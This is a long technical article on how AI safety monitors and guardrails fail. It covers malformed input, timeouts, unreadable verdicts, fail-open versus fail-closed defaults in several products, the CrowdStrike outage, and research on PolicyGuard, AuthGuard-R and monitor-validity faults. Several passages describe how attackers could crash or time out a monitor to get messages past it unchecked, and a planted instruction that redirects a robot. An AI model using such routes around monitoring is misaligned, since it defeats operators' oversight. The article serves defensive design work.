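Input is malformed when it breaks the rules of the format a program reads it as, so the same data can be valid in one format and malformed in another. The menu was valid in its original encoding and became malformed only when a program read it as UTF-8. A request that has lost its closing bracket is malformed JSON, even if every byte is valid UTF-8.

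Much of the text that causes problems for monitors is well formed, such as the Welsh flag emoji, a word in base64 or a Persian verb with a zero-width non-joiner. A monitor may not interpret such text correctly, but it can process it and return a verdict, even a wrong one.

Characters that are too new for a program are also valid. The Unicode Consortium's *Conformance*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, tells programs to accept code points that their version of the standard hasn't assigned, because a later version may assign them. A monitor a year out of date should treat the latest emoji as an unknown character, not as an error. Otherwise it will reject ordinary messages that contain new emoji.

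### The rules for invalid UTF-8

The same chapter requires a program that interprets text to treat invalid bytes as an error and never as characters. The program can stop and report the error, or it can insert a marker, usually �, and continue. The Unicode Consortium strongly discourages silently dropping the bytes, especially in formats that can contain program code, because this joins the text on either side.

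For the words "café menu" in the old file, the three responses give three different results:

| Response to the bad byte | Text that the program gets |
|---|---|
| Report an error | None |
| Insert a marker | caf� menu |
| Drop the byte | caf menu |

Programming languages handle invalid bytes differently by default. Python's decoder raises an error unless the programmer asks for a marker or tells it to ignore the bad byte. JavaScript's standard decoder inserts a marker unless the programmer asks for an error. A monitor in Python and a model service in JavaScript, both with default settings, would therefore treat the menu as in the example. A Teradata database either stops with an error or stores a marker for each bad byte and continues, depending on a session setting.

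Two programs that both replace malformed bytes with a marker may still produce different text. If a damaged character spans three bytes, a program may insert one marker or three and conform to Unicode either way. More and more programs follow a web standard that specifies the number, but Unicode doesn't require it. Unicode does require converters to keep a valid character that follows a bad byte. If that character were the quotation mark closing a JSON value, removing it would change where the value ends.

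In the internet standard for UTF-8, *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, Yergeau (2003) also writes that decoders "MUST protect against decoding invalid sequences". UTF-8 has only one valid encoding for each character, but a carelessly written decoder may also accept longer, forbidden ones. A security check that searches the bytes for a dangerous file path will miss one encoded this way, and the decoder will then convert it to its ordinary form. Yergeau reports that a widespread virus exploited this flaw to attack web servers in 2001.

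That was a reading mismatch, because the check ran normally and gave the wrong answer. A strict decoder prevents this by raising an error instead of decoding the invalid bytes, but the rest of the system then has to handle that error properly.

### Other ways to lose a verdict

A monitor can fail at decoding or at any later step. The table gives an example of a failure at each step, along with a way of handling it that looks reasonable to a programmer but leaves something unchecked.

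| What goes wrong | Example | Tempting response | What goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program can't decode the bytes | The old menu | Skip the file and check the rest of the message | The file |
| The program can't parse the structure | A JSON request has lost its closing bracket | Treat the message as empty | The whole message |
| The item is too long | The monitor reads only the first 512 tokens | Apply the verdict to the whole item | Everything after the cut |
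| The monitor crashes | It runs out of memory on a huge file | Restart it and move on to the next message | The message that crashed it |
| Time runs out | The monitor's server is busy | Go ahead without an answer | The whole message |
| The application can't read the monitor's answer | A language model replies in prose instead of JSON | Look for the word "block" and allow the message if it isn't there | Nothing, but the application may ignore a correct verdict |

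The application can also report the error to a person or retry. Retrying works for temporary problems, such as a busy server, but it rarely helps with malformed input, because the same program will normally fail on the same bytes again. If the message crashed a monitor that also checks other people's messages, each retry may crash it again.

Long items that get cut short are the hardest of these cases to notice because no error appears. The monitor's verdict covers only the first part of the text, but the application receives a single "allow". Cutting can also make valid text malformed. The word "café" takes five bytes in UTF-8, so a program that keeps only the first four cuts the é in half.

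How often a monitor times out depends on the limit the operator sets. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a language model to stop programmers from sending passwords and confidential data to AI coding assistants. In a test with 927 prompts, the monitor typically answered in about 0.7 seconds, but the slowest 5% of answers took more than 2.4 seconds. Its default limit is 10 seconds. With a two-second limit, which might seem generous for a chat service, at least 5% of the prompts would have had no verdict.

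Unreadable answers were more common. PolicyGuard instructs the model to return exactly one JSON object, with the decision "ALLOW", "BLOCK" or "REVIEW", but only 834 of the 927 answers were valid JSON. The problem depends heavily on the model. With the same instructions, Llama 3.1 8B produced valid JSON 84.5% of the time, while Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 always did.

As described in the paper, PolicyGuard blocks any prompt for which it gets an unreadable answer. In the test, however, Park and colleagues used a fallback program to extract decisions from the other 93 answers. The published results (96.5% of sensitive prompts stopped and 3.0% of harmless ones wrongly blocked) therefore include decisions extracted by the fallback program.

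Without the fallback, the results would have depended on whether prompts with unreadable answers were blocked or allowed by default, even though the model's judgement would have been the same. If the 93 unreadable answers were spread evenly over sensitive and harmless prompts, blocking all of those prompts would have raised the share of harmless prompts blocked from 3% to about 13%. Allowing them all would have reduced the share of sensitive prompts blocked from 96.5% to about 87%.

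A fallback can misinterpret a badly formatted answer. For example, a program that searches for the word "allow" will find it in "I cannot allow this".

### How an error becomes permission

A programmer can turn a missing verdict into permission without meaning to. In this short Python example, a monitor returns a list of the problems it finds in a message, and the application sends the message to the model if the list is empty:

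```python
def find_problems(message):
    try:
        return monitor.check(message)
    except Exception:
        return []

if find_problems(message) == []:
    send_to_model(message)
```

The lines after "try" run the monitor. If anything goes wrong, Python jumps to the lines after "except", which return an empty list. The programmer probably added the "except" lines so that one bad file wouldn't crash the application. But the last two lines treat an empty list as proof that the monitor found nothing wrong. When the monitor fails on the old menu, the application gets the same empty list as it would for a message the monitor had read and approved.

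The error message is gone by then, so no later part of the program can tell the two cases apart. To keep them separate, the monitor's function needs a third possible result:

$$\operatorname{Assess}(\mathcal{G}, X) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{block}, \text{no verdict}\}$$

The programmer can then choose whether the third case stops the message or lets it through.

OpenAI's *Quickstart*, a guide to the company's Guardrails software, said as of February 2026 that if a check fails to run, the software by default reports that the check was not triggered and continues. The guide gives an invalid model name as its example of such a failure. An operator who mistyped the name of the model behind a check would therefore have a check that never blocked anything, even when the input was well formed.

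A stricter setting raises an error instead. OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe" and the stricter setting "fail-secure". "Fail-safe" is a confusing name for the default, because many security engineers would use it for a system that stops the message.

The security company Mend has similar software with the same default, but it returns more information. According to Mend's *Error handling*, a failed check returns one value indicating that no rule was broken and another indicating that the check failed to run. An application can use the second value to stop the message, but if its programmer looks only at the first, the failure has the same effect as an approval.

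The same problem affects checks on actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users write small programs that run before the agent uses a tool. Each program returns a number, called an exit code, when it ends. Anthropic explained in July 2025 documentation that exit code 2 blocks the action, while any other error code shows the user a message and lets the agent continue. A Python program that crashes normally ends with exit code 1. So if a bug crashed a Python check meant to stop the agent from deleting files, the user would see an error message, but the agent would still delete the files. Newer versions let the user choose to block the action when a check fails.

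These defaults can be reasonable, because a check may be there only to collect statistics, and a programmer who is still testing it won't want every bug to stop the application. But an operator who never read about the default may wrongly assume that a failed check blocks.

### A known weakness

Software engineers knew about this problem long before AI monitors existed. MITRE's *CWE-636*, another entry in its list of software weaknesses, is called "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')". It covers products designed to fall back after an error to a less secure state than other available options. MITRE says this usually happens because designers want the product to "fail functional", which keeps administration and support costs down. It warns that administrators can get a false sense of security.

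MITRE's example is a network switch, a device that sends each piece of data only to the machine it is meant for. The switch keeps a table of where each machine is connected. If an attacker overfills the table, some switches start sending everything to every machine, including the attacker's. The network keeps working, so its users have no reason to suspect a problem.

GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a page in a public database of security flaws, lists 129 flaws. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes a flaw from April 2026 in fast-jwt, a program that checks the signed passes websites use to recognise their users. A pass can list extra conditions that the checking program must understand. The standard requires the program to reject the pass if it doesn't understand one of them, but fast-jwt accepted such passes. This kind of failure can happen even when the input is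 well formed, if a program accepts something it can't evaluate.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for web applications. The 2025 edition includes "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions". *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), by the training company Secure Code Warrior, explains that the category covers applications that don't prevent an unusual situation, don't notice it, or respond to it badly. It calls the category brand new, but OWASP's 2004 list already had one for improper error handling, and MITRE files the weakness CWE-636 under both.

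MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists the 24 weaknesses in the new category. Several of them apply to AI monitors. "Uncaught Exception" is an error that no part of the program handles, so the monitor crashes. "Detection of Error Condition Without Action" is close to what the Python example does. "Missing Default Case" is code that handles only the answers its programmer expected. For example, an application that refuses a message only if the verdict is "block" will let the message through when the verdict is "error", "review" or blank.

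### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known recent case of a security monitor failing on unexpected data is the July 2024 outage described in CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). CrowdStrike sells a program called a sensor, which runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so that it can start early and stop malicious programs before they do damage. An error in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

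CrowdStrike sends its sensors new detection patterns as data files, which lets it respond to new attacks without changing the sensor's code. In February 2024 it introduced a type of pattern for attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate with each other. The definition of this type had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

Testing and several releases of new patterns failed to reveal the mistake, partly because the test patterns and the first real ones had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value.

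On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which had a specific criterion in the 21st field. A validation program passed both because it, too, was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. When the sensors tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, they read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that this affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services. Ten days later, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

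The data file wasn't corrupt in the usual sense. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* says that null bytes (bytes with the value zero) in the file had nothing to do with the crash. The new pattern matched the official definition, with its 21 fields, and was incompatible only with the code that used it. The crash therefore resembles the disagreements between parsers more than it resembles the old menu.

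CrowdStrike corrected the sensor so that it supplies all 21 values, and added a check that stops it from reading past the end of the list. The check alone would have prevented the crash, but the sensor would have returned no verdict, because it needs the 21st value to determine whether the pattern matches. The company also began testing every field with values other than wildcards, and releasing new patterns to a small group of machines first.

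Operators of AI monitors can learn the most from the validator's mistake. A test can't find an error in an assumption that it shares with the program it is testing. Suppose a monitor's developers add "review" as a third verdict and update their test program to match. The test will pass, even if the customer's application still handles only "allow" and "block".

The outage is much weaker evidence about how AI monitors fail. The faulty component used behavioural rules, which CrowdStrike describes as "separate and distinct" from the sensor's AI. The data came from the company's own update, not from a message the sensor was inspecting, and no attacker was involved. Most AI monitors also don't run in the kernel. If one written in Python tries to read the 21st item in a list of 20, Python raises an error, and an application that catches the error can keep running without a verdict. CrowdStrike's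 customers knew within hours that something was wrong, but an operator whose application ignores such errors might not find out for months.

### How much evidence there is for AI monitors

There is little public evidence of malformed input crashing AI monitors in actual use. Documentation from OpenAI, Mend and Anthropic describes what their software does after a check fails, but not how often checks fail or whether malformed input is a common cause. PolicyGuard's unreadable answers are a measured case of monitor output that didn't fit the required format, but Park and colleagues generated the prompts themselves, so the result is weak evidence about malformed input in real traffic.

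A closer case in GCVE's list is a flaw in OpenClaw, an AI agent. Its code for the chat service Mattermost could "fall open" when the channel type was missing, so that a missing value was treated as permission. However, the fault was in an access check rather than a monitor that reads content, and the entry doesn't describe an attack that used it.

Older security products give a stronger reason to expect the problem. Ptacek and Newsham could crash or overload every network monitor they tested. AI monitors also have to parse data from strangers, often in more formats, and there is no obvious reason their parsers would be free of such bugs.

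The shortage of reports is weak evidence that failures are rare. MITRE observed in 2008 that design flaws of this kind seldom become public, because they are hard to fix. It is also easy to overlook an AI monitor that fails open. The customer with the old menu gets a good translation and has no reason to complain. If the application discards the error, the operator's records show only that the monitor found no problems.

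## Failing open and failing closed

When the monitor crashed on the old French menu, the application still had to either send the file to the model or block it. An application fails open if it lets an item through when the monitor gives no verdict, and fails closed if it blocks the item. The customer gets a translation if the application fails open, but otherwise sees an error and has to save the file in another encoding or give up.

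Some papers also say that a monitor "fails open" when it approves a harmful message, or "fails closed" when it blocks a harmless one. In those cases the monitor ran normally but gave the wrong answer. The first mistake is a false allow and the second is a false block.

| | Harmful message | Harmless message |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor returns "allow" | False allow | Correct |
| The monitor returns "block" | Correct | False block |
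| No verdict, and the application fails open | Goes through unchecked | Goes through unchecked |
| No verdict, and the application fails closed | Stops unchecked | Stops unchecked |

Engineers need to distinguish false allows from failing open because they require different fixes. Better training can reduce false allows, but it doesn't help when the monitor fails to finish processing a message. Configuring the monitor to fail closed blocks those unprocessed messages but doesn't reduce false allows.

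### A principle from 1975

The idea of failing closed is much older than AI monitors. MITRE traces it to a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who listed eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. One principle, which they credited to a 1965 suggestion, was "fail-safe defaults", meaning that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to grant it.

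They gave two reasons. The first is that the designers of a large system will overlook some cases, and it is safer if those cases end in a refusal. The second is that bugs are easier to find in a system that refuses by default. A bug in a program that grants permission will tend to turn away people who should get in, and they will complain, while a bug in a program that looks for reasons to refuse will tend to let in people who should be refused, and nobody may notice.

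Most AI monitors are of the kind that Saltzer and Schroeder warned against. A content filter allows any message that it finds no reason to block. Failing closed applies their principle only when the filter returns nothing, so the filter still allows any harmful message that it misjudges.

Mend and OpenAI both use "fail-safe" to mean letting a request continue after a failed check, so operators can't rely on the word when they compare products. They should find out whether each product lets the message through when a check fails.

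### The argument and its objections

The argument for failing closed has three premises: a missing verdict is not evidence that a message is safe, an attacker may be able to prevent the monitor from giving a verdict, and letting harm through is worse than stopping harmless work.

An operator installs a monitor because some messages are harmful and the application can't identify them. If the monitor returns nothing, the operator knows no more about the message than before. Penserai's *LLM Guardrails*, the documentation for a gateway called Acteon that checks actions such as sending a message, argues that someone who turns on a safety check will naturally assume an action can't go ahead if the check didn't run.

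A missing verdict is also no evidence of danger if the fault has nothing to do with what the message contains. The share of harmful messages among those without a verdict will then be the same as among all messages, which is small on most services. Most faults are probably accidents, such as a busy server, an expired password or an old file format. But when a check fails, an application usually can't tell whether somebody made it fail.

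Penserai's main reason for failing closed is that, if the system fails open, an attacker who can force the monitor to time out "gets a free pass past the guard".

However, failing closed lets the same attacker cause an outage. If one message can take down a monitor that everybody shares, the whole service stops. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that a strict limit on how much a monitor may write doesn't solve this problem, because failing open at the limit lets attackers through and failing closed denies service to legitimate users.

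An operator can limit the outage that failing closed causes. MITRE recommends dividing a product's resources so that a failure in one part doesn't affect the rest. If a monitor checks each customer's messages in a separate process, a file that crashes one process leaves the others running, so failing closed blocks little beyond the attacker's own message. An outage is also much easier to notice than a harmful message that slipped through.

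Park and colleagues justify the design of PolicyGuard, their monitor for prompts to AI coding assistants, by arguing that a leaked password cannot be made secret again, while a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences a programmer.

Programmers may switch off a monitor that interrupts their work, though. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many developers used an option that turns off all the permission checks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*. Those interruptions came from permission prompts, not from a monitor that had failed closed, but a programmer who can't work at all because a monitor is down has an even stronger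 motive to get rid of it.

Anthropic responded with an automatic mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. This became the default on several plans in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains the change partly by users' desire not to be interrupted. Saltzer and Schroeder had the same concern, and another of their eight principles is that protection should be easy enough for people to use correctly as a routine.

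The objection is weaker where users can't turn off the monitor themselves, as with a bank's customer chatbot, although a manager at the bank could still turn it off after receiving enough complaints.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A robot arm that is pressing on something can't safely ignore further commands. An agent that halts halfway through moving a company's files may leave them split between two places. Someone in distress who writes to a support service may get an error message. The CrowdStrike outage did great damage without an attacker, because computers stopped working. In cases like these, the system needs a safe third option besides "allow" and "stop".

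### When failing closed costs less

The argument and the objections disagree about how likely harm is and what each mistake costs, so it helps to put numbers on them. Let *p* be the chance that an item without a verdict is harmful, *H* the harm it does if it goes through, and *C* the cost of stopping a harmless item. Failing open costs *H* whenever the item is harmful, which is *pH* on average. Failing closed costs *C* whenever the item is harmless, or (1 − *p*)*C* on average. Failing closed is better when

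$$pH > (1 - p)C, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad p > \frac{C}{H + C}$$

Suppose that *H* is 500 and *C* is 1, so that one harmful message does as much damage as 500 wrongful stops. Failing closed is then better if more than 1 in 501 of the items without a verdict are harmful, or about 0.2%. For every 1,000 such items, the costs are:

| *p* | Harmful items | Harmless items | Cost of failing open | Cost of failing closed |
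|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 999 | 500 | 999 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 950 | 25,000 | 950 |

With *p* at 0.001, failing open does about half as much expected harm as failing closed, even though a harmful message is 500 times worse than a wrongful stop. Comparing how bad the two errors are is therefore not enough to choose between failing open and failing closed, although Park and colleagues and Penserai both rely on that comparison. Penserai advises operators to fail open if a missed action would be worse than a security bypass. In the first row, operators who followed that advice would fail closed, which is the more harmful option.

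The value of *p* can rise a lot when attackers are able to cause the fault. Imagine a service with 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. If a fault strikes 1% of messages at random, the monitor gives no verdict on 999 harmless messages and 1 harmful one, so *p* is 0.001. Now suppose that attackers discover what triggers the fault, and half of the harmful messages trigger it. The monitor then gives no verdict on 50 harmful messages and the same 999 harmless ones, so *p* rises to 50 out of 1,049, or nearly 0.05.

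Much less than that would change the answer. If two of the 100 harmful messages trigger the fault, failing open results in a loss of 1,000 and failing closed in a loss of 999.

So *p* depends on the kind of fault. When a data centre loses power, no message gets a verdict, and *p* is the ordinary share of harmful messages, at least until attackers learn that the monitor is down. A decoding error comes from the message's content, which the sender chooses, so *p* may be higher. An operator who expects only moderate harm could reasonably fail open during a short outage and fail closed on messages the monitor can't decode.

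The rule applies to one item at a time, so it leaves out how long a fault lasts. Suppose an operator mistypes the name of the monitor's model, and 1,000 messages a day get no verdict, one of them harmful. If the system fails closed, it blocks 999 harmless messages on the first day, a loss of 999, but users complain and somebody corrects the name that evening. If it fails open, the loss is only 500 a day, but nobody complains and the fault continues. The total loss passes 999 by the end of the second day and reaches 45,000 after 90 days. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's point about bugs that go unnoticed, and it favours failing closed even when no attacker is involved. An alert could give the same early warning without blocking any messages, as long as somebody reads it.

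The rule also ignores users who turn the monitor off because failing closed annoys them, and counting them favours failing open. If three of the service's 100 daily harmful messages trigger the fault, the loss is 1,500 from failing open and 999 from failing closed. But if failing closed leads 1% of users to turn the monitor off, one harmful message a day will reach the model through them, assuming the monitor would otherwise have caught it. The loss from failing closed then rises to about 1,490, almost as much as from failing open. If 50 harmful messages trigger the fault, failing closed remains better until almost half of the users have turned the monitor off.

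Nobody can measure *H* and *C* precisely, but a rough ratio is often good enough. If a harmful item is only ten times as bad as a wrongful stop, failing closed is the better choice when *p* is above 9%. If it is a million times as bad, as it might be for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, failing closed is better even when only one item in a million is harmful.

### What products do by default

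Companies have made different choices about whether to fail open or closed. The guards in Grafana's software for observing AI systems check requests before the model receives them. Cisco's DefenseClaw checks the prompts and tool calls of coding agents. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, filters prompts to, and replies from, the models it hosts. Grafana's *Set up guards*, Cisco's *Fail modes* and Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describe this behaviour. The table compares the three products with Mend's software and Acteon.

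| Product | What happens by default when a check fails | What an operator can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Grafana's guards | The request continues | Choose to fail closed |
| Mend's guardrails | The request continues, with a note that the check failed | Choose a strict mode that raises an error |
| Acteon | The gateway denies the action | Choose to fail open |
| DefenseClaw, if it can't reach its gateway | The action continues, with a warning | Choose to block |
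| DefenseClaw, if the gateway's answer is unusable | The action continues, with a warning | Choose to block, in a separate setting |
| Microsoft's content filter | The request completes without filtering | Make the application look for an error note |

Acteon is the only one of these that fails closed by default, and it used to fail open. Penserai changed the default after version 0.1 and told operators who had relied on the old behaviour to choose it explicitly. It also asks anyone who does so to explain the choice in a comment in the configuration file, so the next operator knows it was deliberate.

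The strict mode in Mend's software raises an error when a check fails, but that alone doesn't block the message. The application still has to handle the error, and the short Python program in the previous section would handle it by allowing the message.

Grafana makes the opposite choice in another part of the same product, an optional feature that removes sensitive text from conversations before storing them. If the feature can't load its current rules, it keeps using the last ones it loaded. If it has none, it rejects the record rather than store the uncleaned text, and returns a temporary error so that the sender can try again. The different defaults make sense because a user is waiting for the model's reply, but usually nobody is waiting for a record to reach storage, so a delay there does little harm.

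Cisco separates two kinds of failure because it thinks they have different causes. If DefenseClaw can't reach its gateway, the gateway is probably restarting, and disabling a programmer's tools would be worse than a brief gap in monitoring. If the gateway returns an unusable answer, somebody has probably configured it wrongly, and blocking makes the problem "impossible to ignore". Cisco still recommends failing open in both cases for programmers' laptops, automated build systems and live services that need only best-effort monitoring. For a stricter service with a single customer organisation, it recommends blocking only after unusable answers. It recommends blocking in both cases only for regulated services that several organisations share, and warns that these will stop running during even a short gateway restart.

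This is a sensible way to match the setting to the stakes, but whether the gateway is unreachable or gives an unusable answer doesn't show whether the cause was an accident or an attack. A message that crashes the gateway also makes it unreachable. The setting recommended for a strict service with one customer could let such a message through, because it blocks only when the gateway gives an unusable answer. Unusable answers can also occur without a configuration error, as when PolicyGuard's language model produced badly formatted ones.

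DefenseClaw still contains an older setting, also named "fail_mode", whose default value is "closed". The scripts that block actions don't read this setting, so an operator who sees "closed" might think that the system blocks actions after a failure when it actually lets everything through. Cisco warns about this in its documentation and labels the old setting in its editor.

When Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the application still gets the model's text, along with the usual code for a successful request. The only sign that the text wasn't filtered is an error note, "The contents are not filtered", in the part of the response that normally holds the filter's results. When the filter blocks a prompt, the request fails with an error that is hard to overlook. A programmer who tests the application with a forbidden prompt will therefore see the filter work, and may never learn that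 a successful response can also mean that the filter didn't run. Microsoft advises developers to check for the error note.

### PolicyGuard and AuthGuard-R

PolicyGuard blocks the prompt whenever anything goes wrong. Park and colleagues list four cases: its language model exceeds the time limit, the model's answer isn't valid JSON or contains no decision, the request to the model fails, or the model returns a decision that the program doesn't recognise. A request can fail because of a network fault or an expired login, and an expired login locks out every programmer in the company until somebody renews it.

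When a monitor fails closed, how reliably the model follows the required format matters almost as much as its judgement. Without the fallback program, Park and colleagues' preferred model would have wrongly blocked around 13% of harmless prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5, which always kept to the format, wrongly blocked only 1.8%, but it stopped 86.4% of the sensitive prompts, compared with 96.5% for the preferred model with the fallback. The published results favour the preferred model, but a company that also had to worry about programmers disabling the monitor might well choose Claude Haiku 4.5.

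*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a more flexible design for robots that take their plans from a language model. In its example, a hospital robot has to take medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice with an instruction to deliver everything to Station 103. Going there would be physically safe, but nobody authorised it.

In one robot design, an operator first signs a digital description of the mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places and times. Before each movement, a program called the gate checks the proposed action against this list and rejects anything not on it. A separate program checks whether the action is physically safe, and the robot moves only if both approve. This is much closer than a content filter to what Saltzer and Schroeder intended, because the gate checks for permission rather than signs of harm.

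The gate also rejects an action if a field is missing, its information about the robot is out of date, or the checking program fails. Chepuri and Srivastava recognise that a robot that rejects every action could be dangerous, so they propose a small set of emergency actions that the operator approves in advance. The robot may stop moving, stop applying a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help. Each is allowed only under narrow conditions.

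One of their own tests shows why the conditions need to be written carefully. The robot was supposed to return to its base only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the signed mission left that condition out. The gate therefore accepted an order to return that it should have rejected. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same order. An attacker who can't make a robot do something harmful might still fake an emergency to send it home before it delivers the medicine.

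Chepuri and Srivastava also warn that the whole design would be defeated if the robot's controller started taking commands directly from the language model when the gate crashed. The gate has to be part of the only route to the motors, so that the robot cannot move without it.

In 240 attack trials, two language models proposed 109 unauthorised actions, and the gate rejected all of them. It also accepted all seven harmless actions in a separate test. These results are encouraging for a gate that is running, but the trials didn't include one that had crashed or lost its connection, so the emergency actions and the protected route to the motors are still untested proposals.

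### Designs in between

An operator who finds neither default acceptable can use a simpler backup check. For instance, if a monitor based on a language model times out, a list of fixed rules can check the message instead. Grafana takes a related approach by using the last rules it loaded.

A backup monitor works well when failures are accidental but poorly when attackers cause them. Suppose it catches half of the harmful items and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones, and the application lets the rest through. With the earlier costs and *p* at 0.001, 1,000 items without a verdict would cost about 260, compared with 500 for failing open and 999 for failing closed. With *p* at 0.05, they would cost about 12,500, compared with 950 for failing closed. The backup should share as little as possible with the main monitor, since a file that crashes a shared parser will stop both. The backup can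 fail too, so the operator still has to choose a default for that case.

Reduced permissions lower *H* instead of *p*. If the monitor fails while an assistant is working through a user's inbox, the assistant could keep summarising emails but lose the ability to send or delete anything until the monitor is back. If this cut the possible harm from 500 to 5, failing closed would be better only if more than one item in six were harmful, so the assistant could keep working even with *p* at 0.05. Some harm would still be possible, because a hidden instruction could distort the summary.

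Limits like these take work to maintain. Claude Code offers a sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools to limit the damage they can do. Anthropic calls it safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new ability the agent needs.

A third possibility is to hold the item for a person to review. Claude Code's automatic mode does something similar when its classifier blocks actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent first looks for another approach, and the user gets a permission prompt if the blocks continue. The Decoder reports that the limits are three blocks in a row or twenty in total. In these cases the classifier has returned a verdict, but an operator could also send an item to a person when the verdict is missing.

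Human review suits cases like the French menu, which a person can recognise as harmless in seconds, but it doesn't suit large numbers of them. On the service with 100,000 messages a day, a fault that affects 1% of messages produces 1,000 items to review. At a minute each, that is almost 17 hours of work, and reviewers in a hurry will develop the same fatigue as Claude Code's users. Reviewers must also be able to see what the monitor couldn't read, because an email with a hidden instruction will otherwise look normal to them.

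An operator can reserve people's attention for the actions that matter most by making the response depend on the level of risk. Chepuri and Srivastava do this for approvals. Their gate gives each action *a* in situation *s* a risk score *ρ*, and the number of people who must approve it is

$$\operatorname{Req}(a, s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \rho(a, s) < \tau_1 \\ 2 & \text{if } \tau_1 \le \rho(a, s) < \tau_2 \\ t & \text{if } \rho(a, s) \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

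where *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ are thresholds and *t* is a number that the organisation chooses. Driving down a public corridor needs only the operator's approval. Entering a restricted area may also need a supervisor's, and handling hazardous material may need several people's. The language model can't lower the score by describing the action more innocently, because the gate first converts each action to a standard type.

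The same approach would work when the monitor returns no verdict. If reading a calendar entry could do at most twice as much harm as a wrongful stop, failing closed is worthwhile only when more than a third of the unchecked requests are harmful. If a payment could do 5,000 times as much harm as a wrongful stop, that threshold drops to one in 5,001. So an agent whose monitor is down might keep reading the calendar, ask a person before it sends an email, and make no payments.

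For this to work, the program that assigns the level of risk must keep running when the monitor doesn't. A fixed list of tools is enough for many agents, because every proposed call includes the tool's name. Any tool that isn't on the list should count as high-risk. Otherwise a newly added tool would fail open because nobody had classified it yet.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and allows providers to achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". It doesn't settle whether a monitor should fail open or closed.

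The wording makes a fail-safe plan optional. The Act also doesn't define "fail-safe", which some companies use to mean letting a request continue. A provider could probably justify failing open in one system and failing closed in another if it could show that each choice made the system more robust. Article 15 separately requires protection against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses, so a monitor that anyone can get past by crashing it would be harder to justify.

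The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or serve as safety components in certain regulated products. It usually doesn't cover ordinary chatbots or coding assistants. The Act originally applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to those in regulated products a year later. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

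## Checking that a monitor still sees and still acts

Failing closed protects an application only if the application detects that it has no verdict. Sometimes the monitor runs and no program reports an error, but harmful text still gets through because it never reached the monitor or because nothing acted on the monitor's verdict.

*Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) describes a failure in NeMo Guardrails, software for adding checks to language models. One of its detectors searches a model's replies for a forbidden pattern. In Liao's test, the detector found the pattern and returned a positive result, but the code that turns results into decisions had no rule for that result, so the software let the reply through. The next version added the rule and blocked the same reply.

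A better detector wouldn't have helped, since this one was right. Neither would failing closed, because no verdict was missing.

### Four ways to lose the evidence

Liao searched public code changes and bug reports for repairs of such faults and confirmed 18 cases in 11 groups of related software projects. To count, the faulty version had to keep working otherwise, so its users would have had little reason to complain. Liao sorts the cases into four families:

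| Liao's name | What goes wrong | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | The evidence is attached to a different part of the data from the one the monitor reads | A checker found a forbidden tool call inside a message, but the label "pending" was only on the message as a whole, so the checker discarded its finding | 5 |
| Adapter | Nothing turns the monitor's finding into an action | The NeMo detector | 5 |
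| Authority | Several fields describe the same event, and the monitor relies on the wrong one | The text of a message is harmless, but a separate field contains a forbidden tool call | 4 |
| Surface | The software accepts a new kind of input, or adds it after the check | A monitor that reads text messages doesn't receive images | 4 |

The surface cases are reading mismatches. In the NeMo case, by contrast, the monitor read everything and answered correctly.

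In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault reached a point of enforcement, where the software should have blocked or changed a message, stopped a tool call or applied a limit. The evidence is strongest for seven of these, because Liao observed the software's own action change after the repair. Another six involved a configured enforcement step, and one used a stand-in for the program that acts on the monitor's finding. In three of the other four cases, the fault affected the information given to an evaluator or a safety prompt, and in the fourth it affected only a record for observers.

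### Testing with a harmless marker

Liao confirmed each case with a marker, a harmless piece of text that the monitor should react to, such as the name of a forbidden tool or a made-up password. The test, which Liao calls a "canary contract", has four steps:

1. Put the marker only on the path that the repair changed.
2. Check whether the monitor received it.
3. Check separately whether the expected action followed.
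4. Run the same test on the versions before and after the repair.

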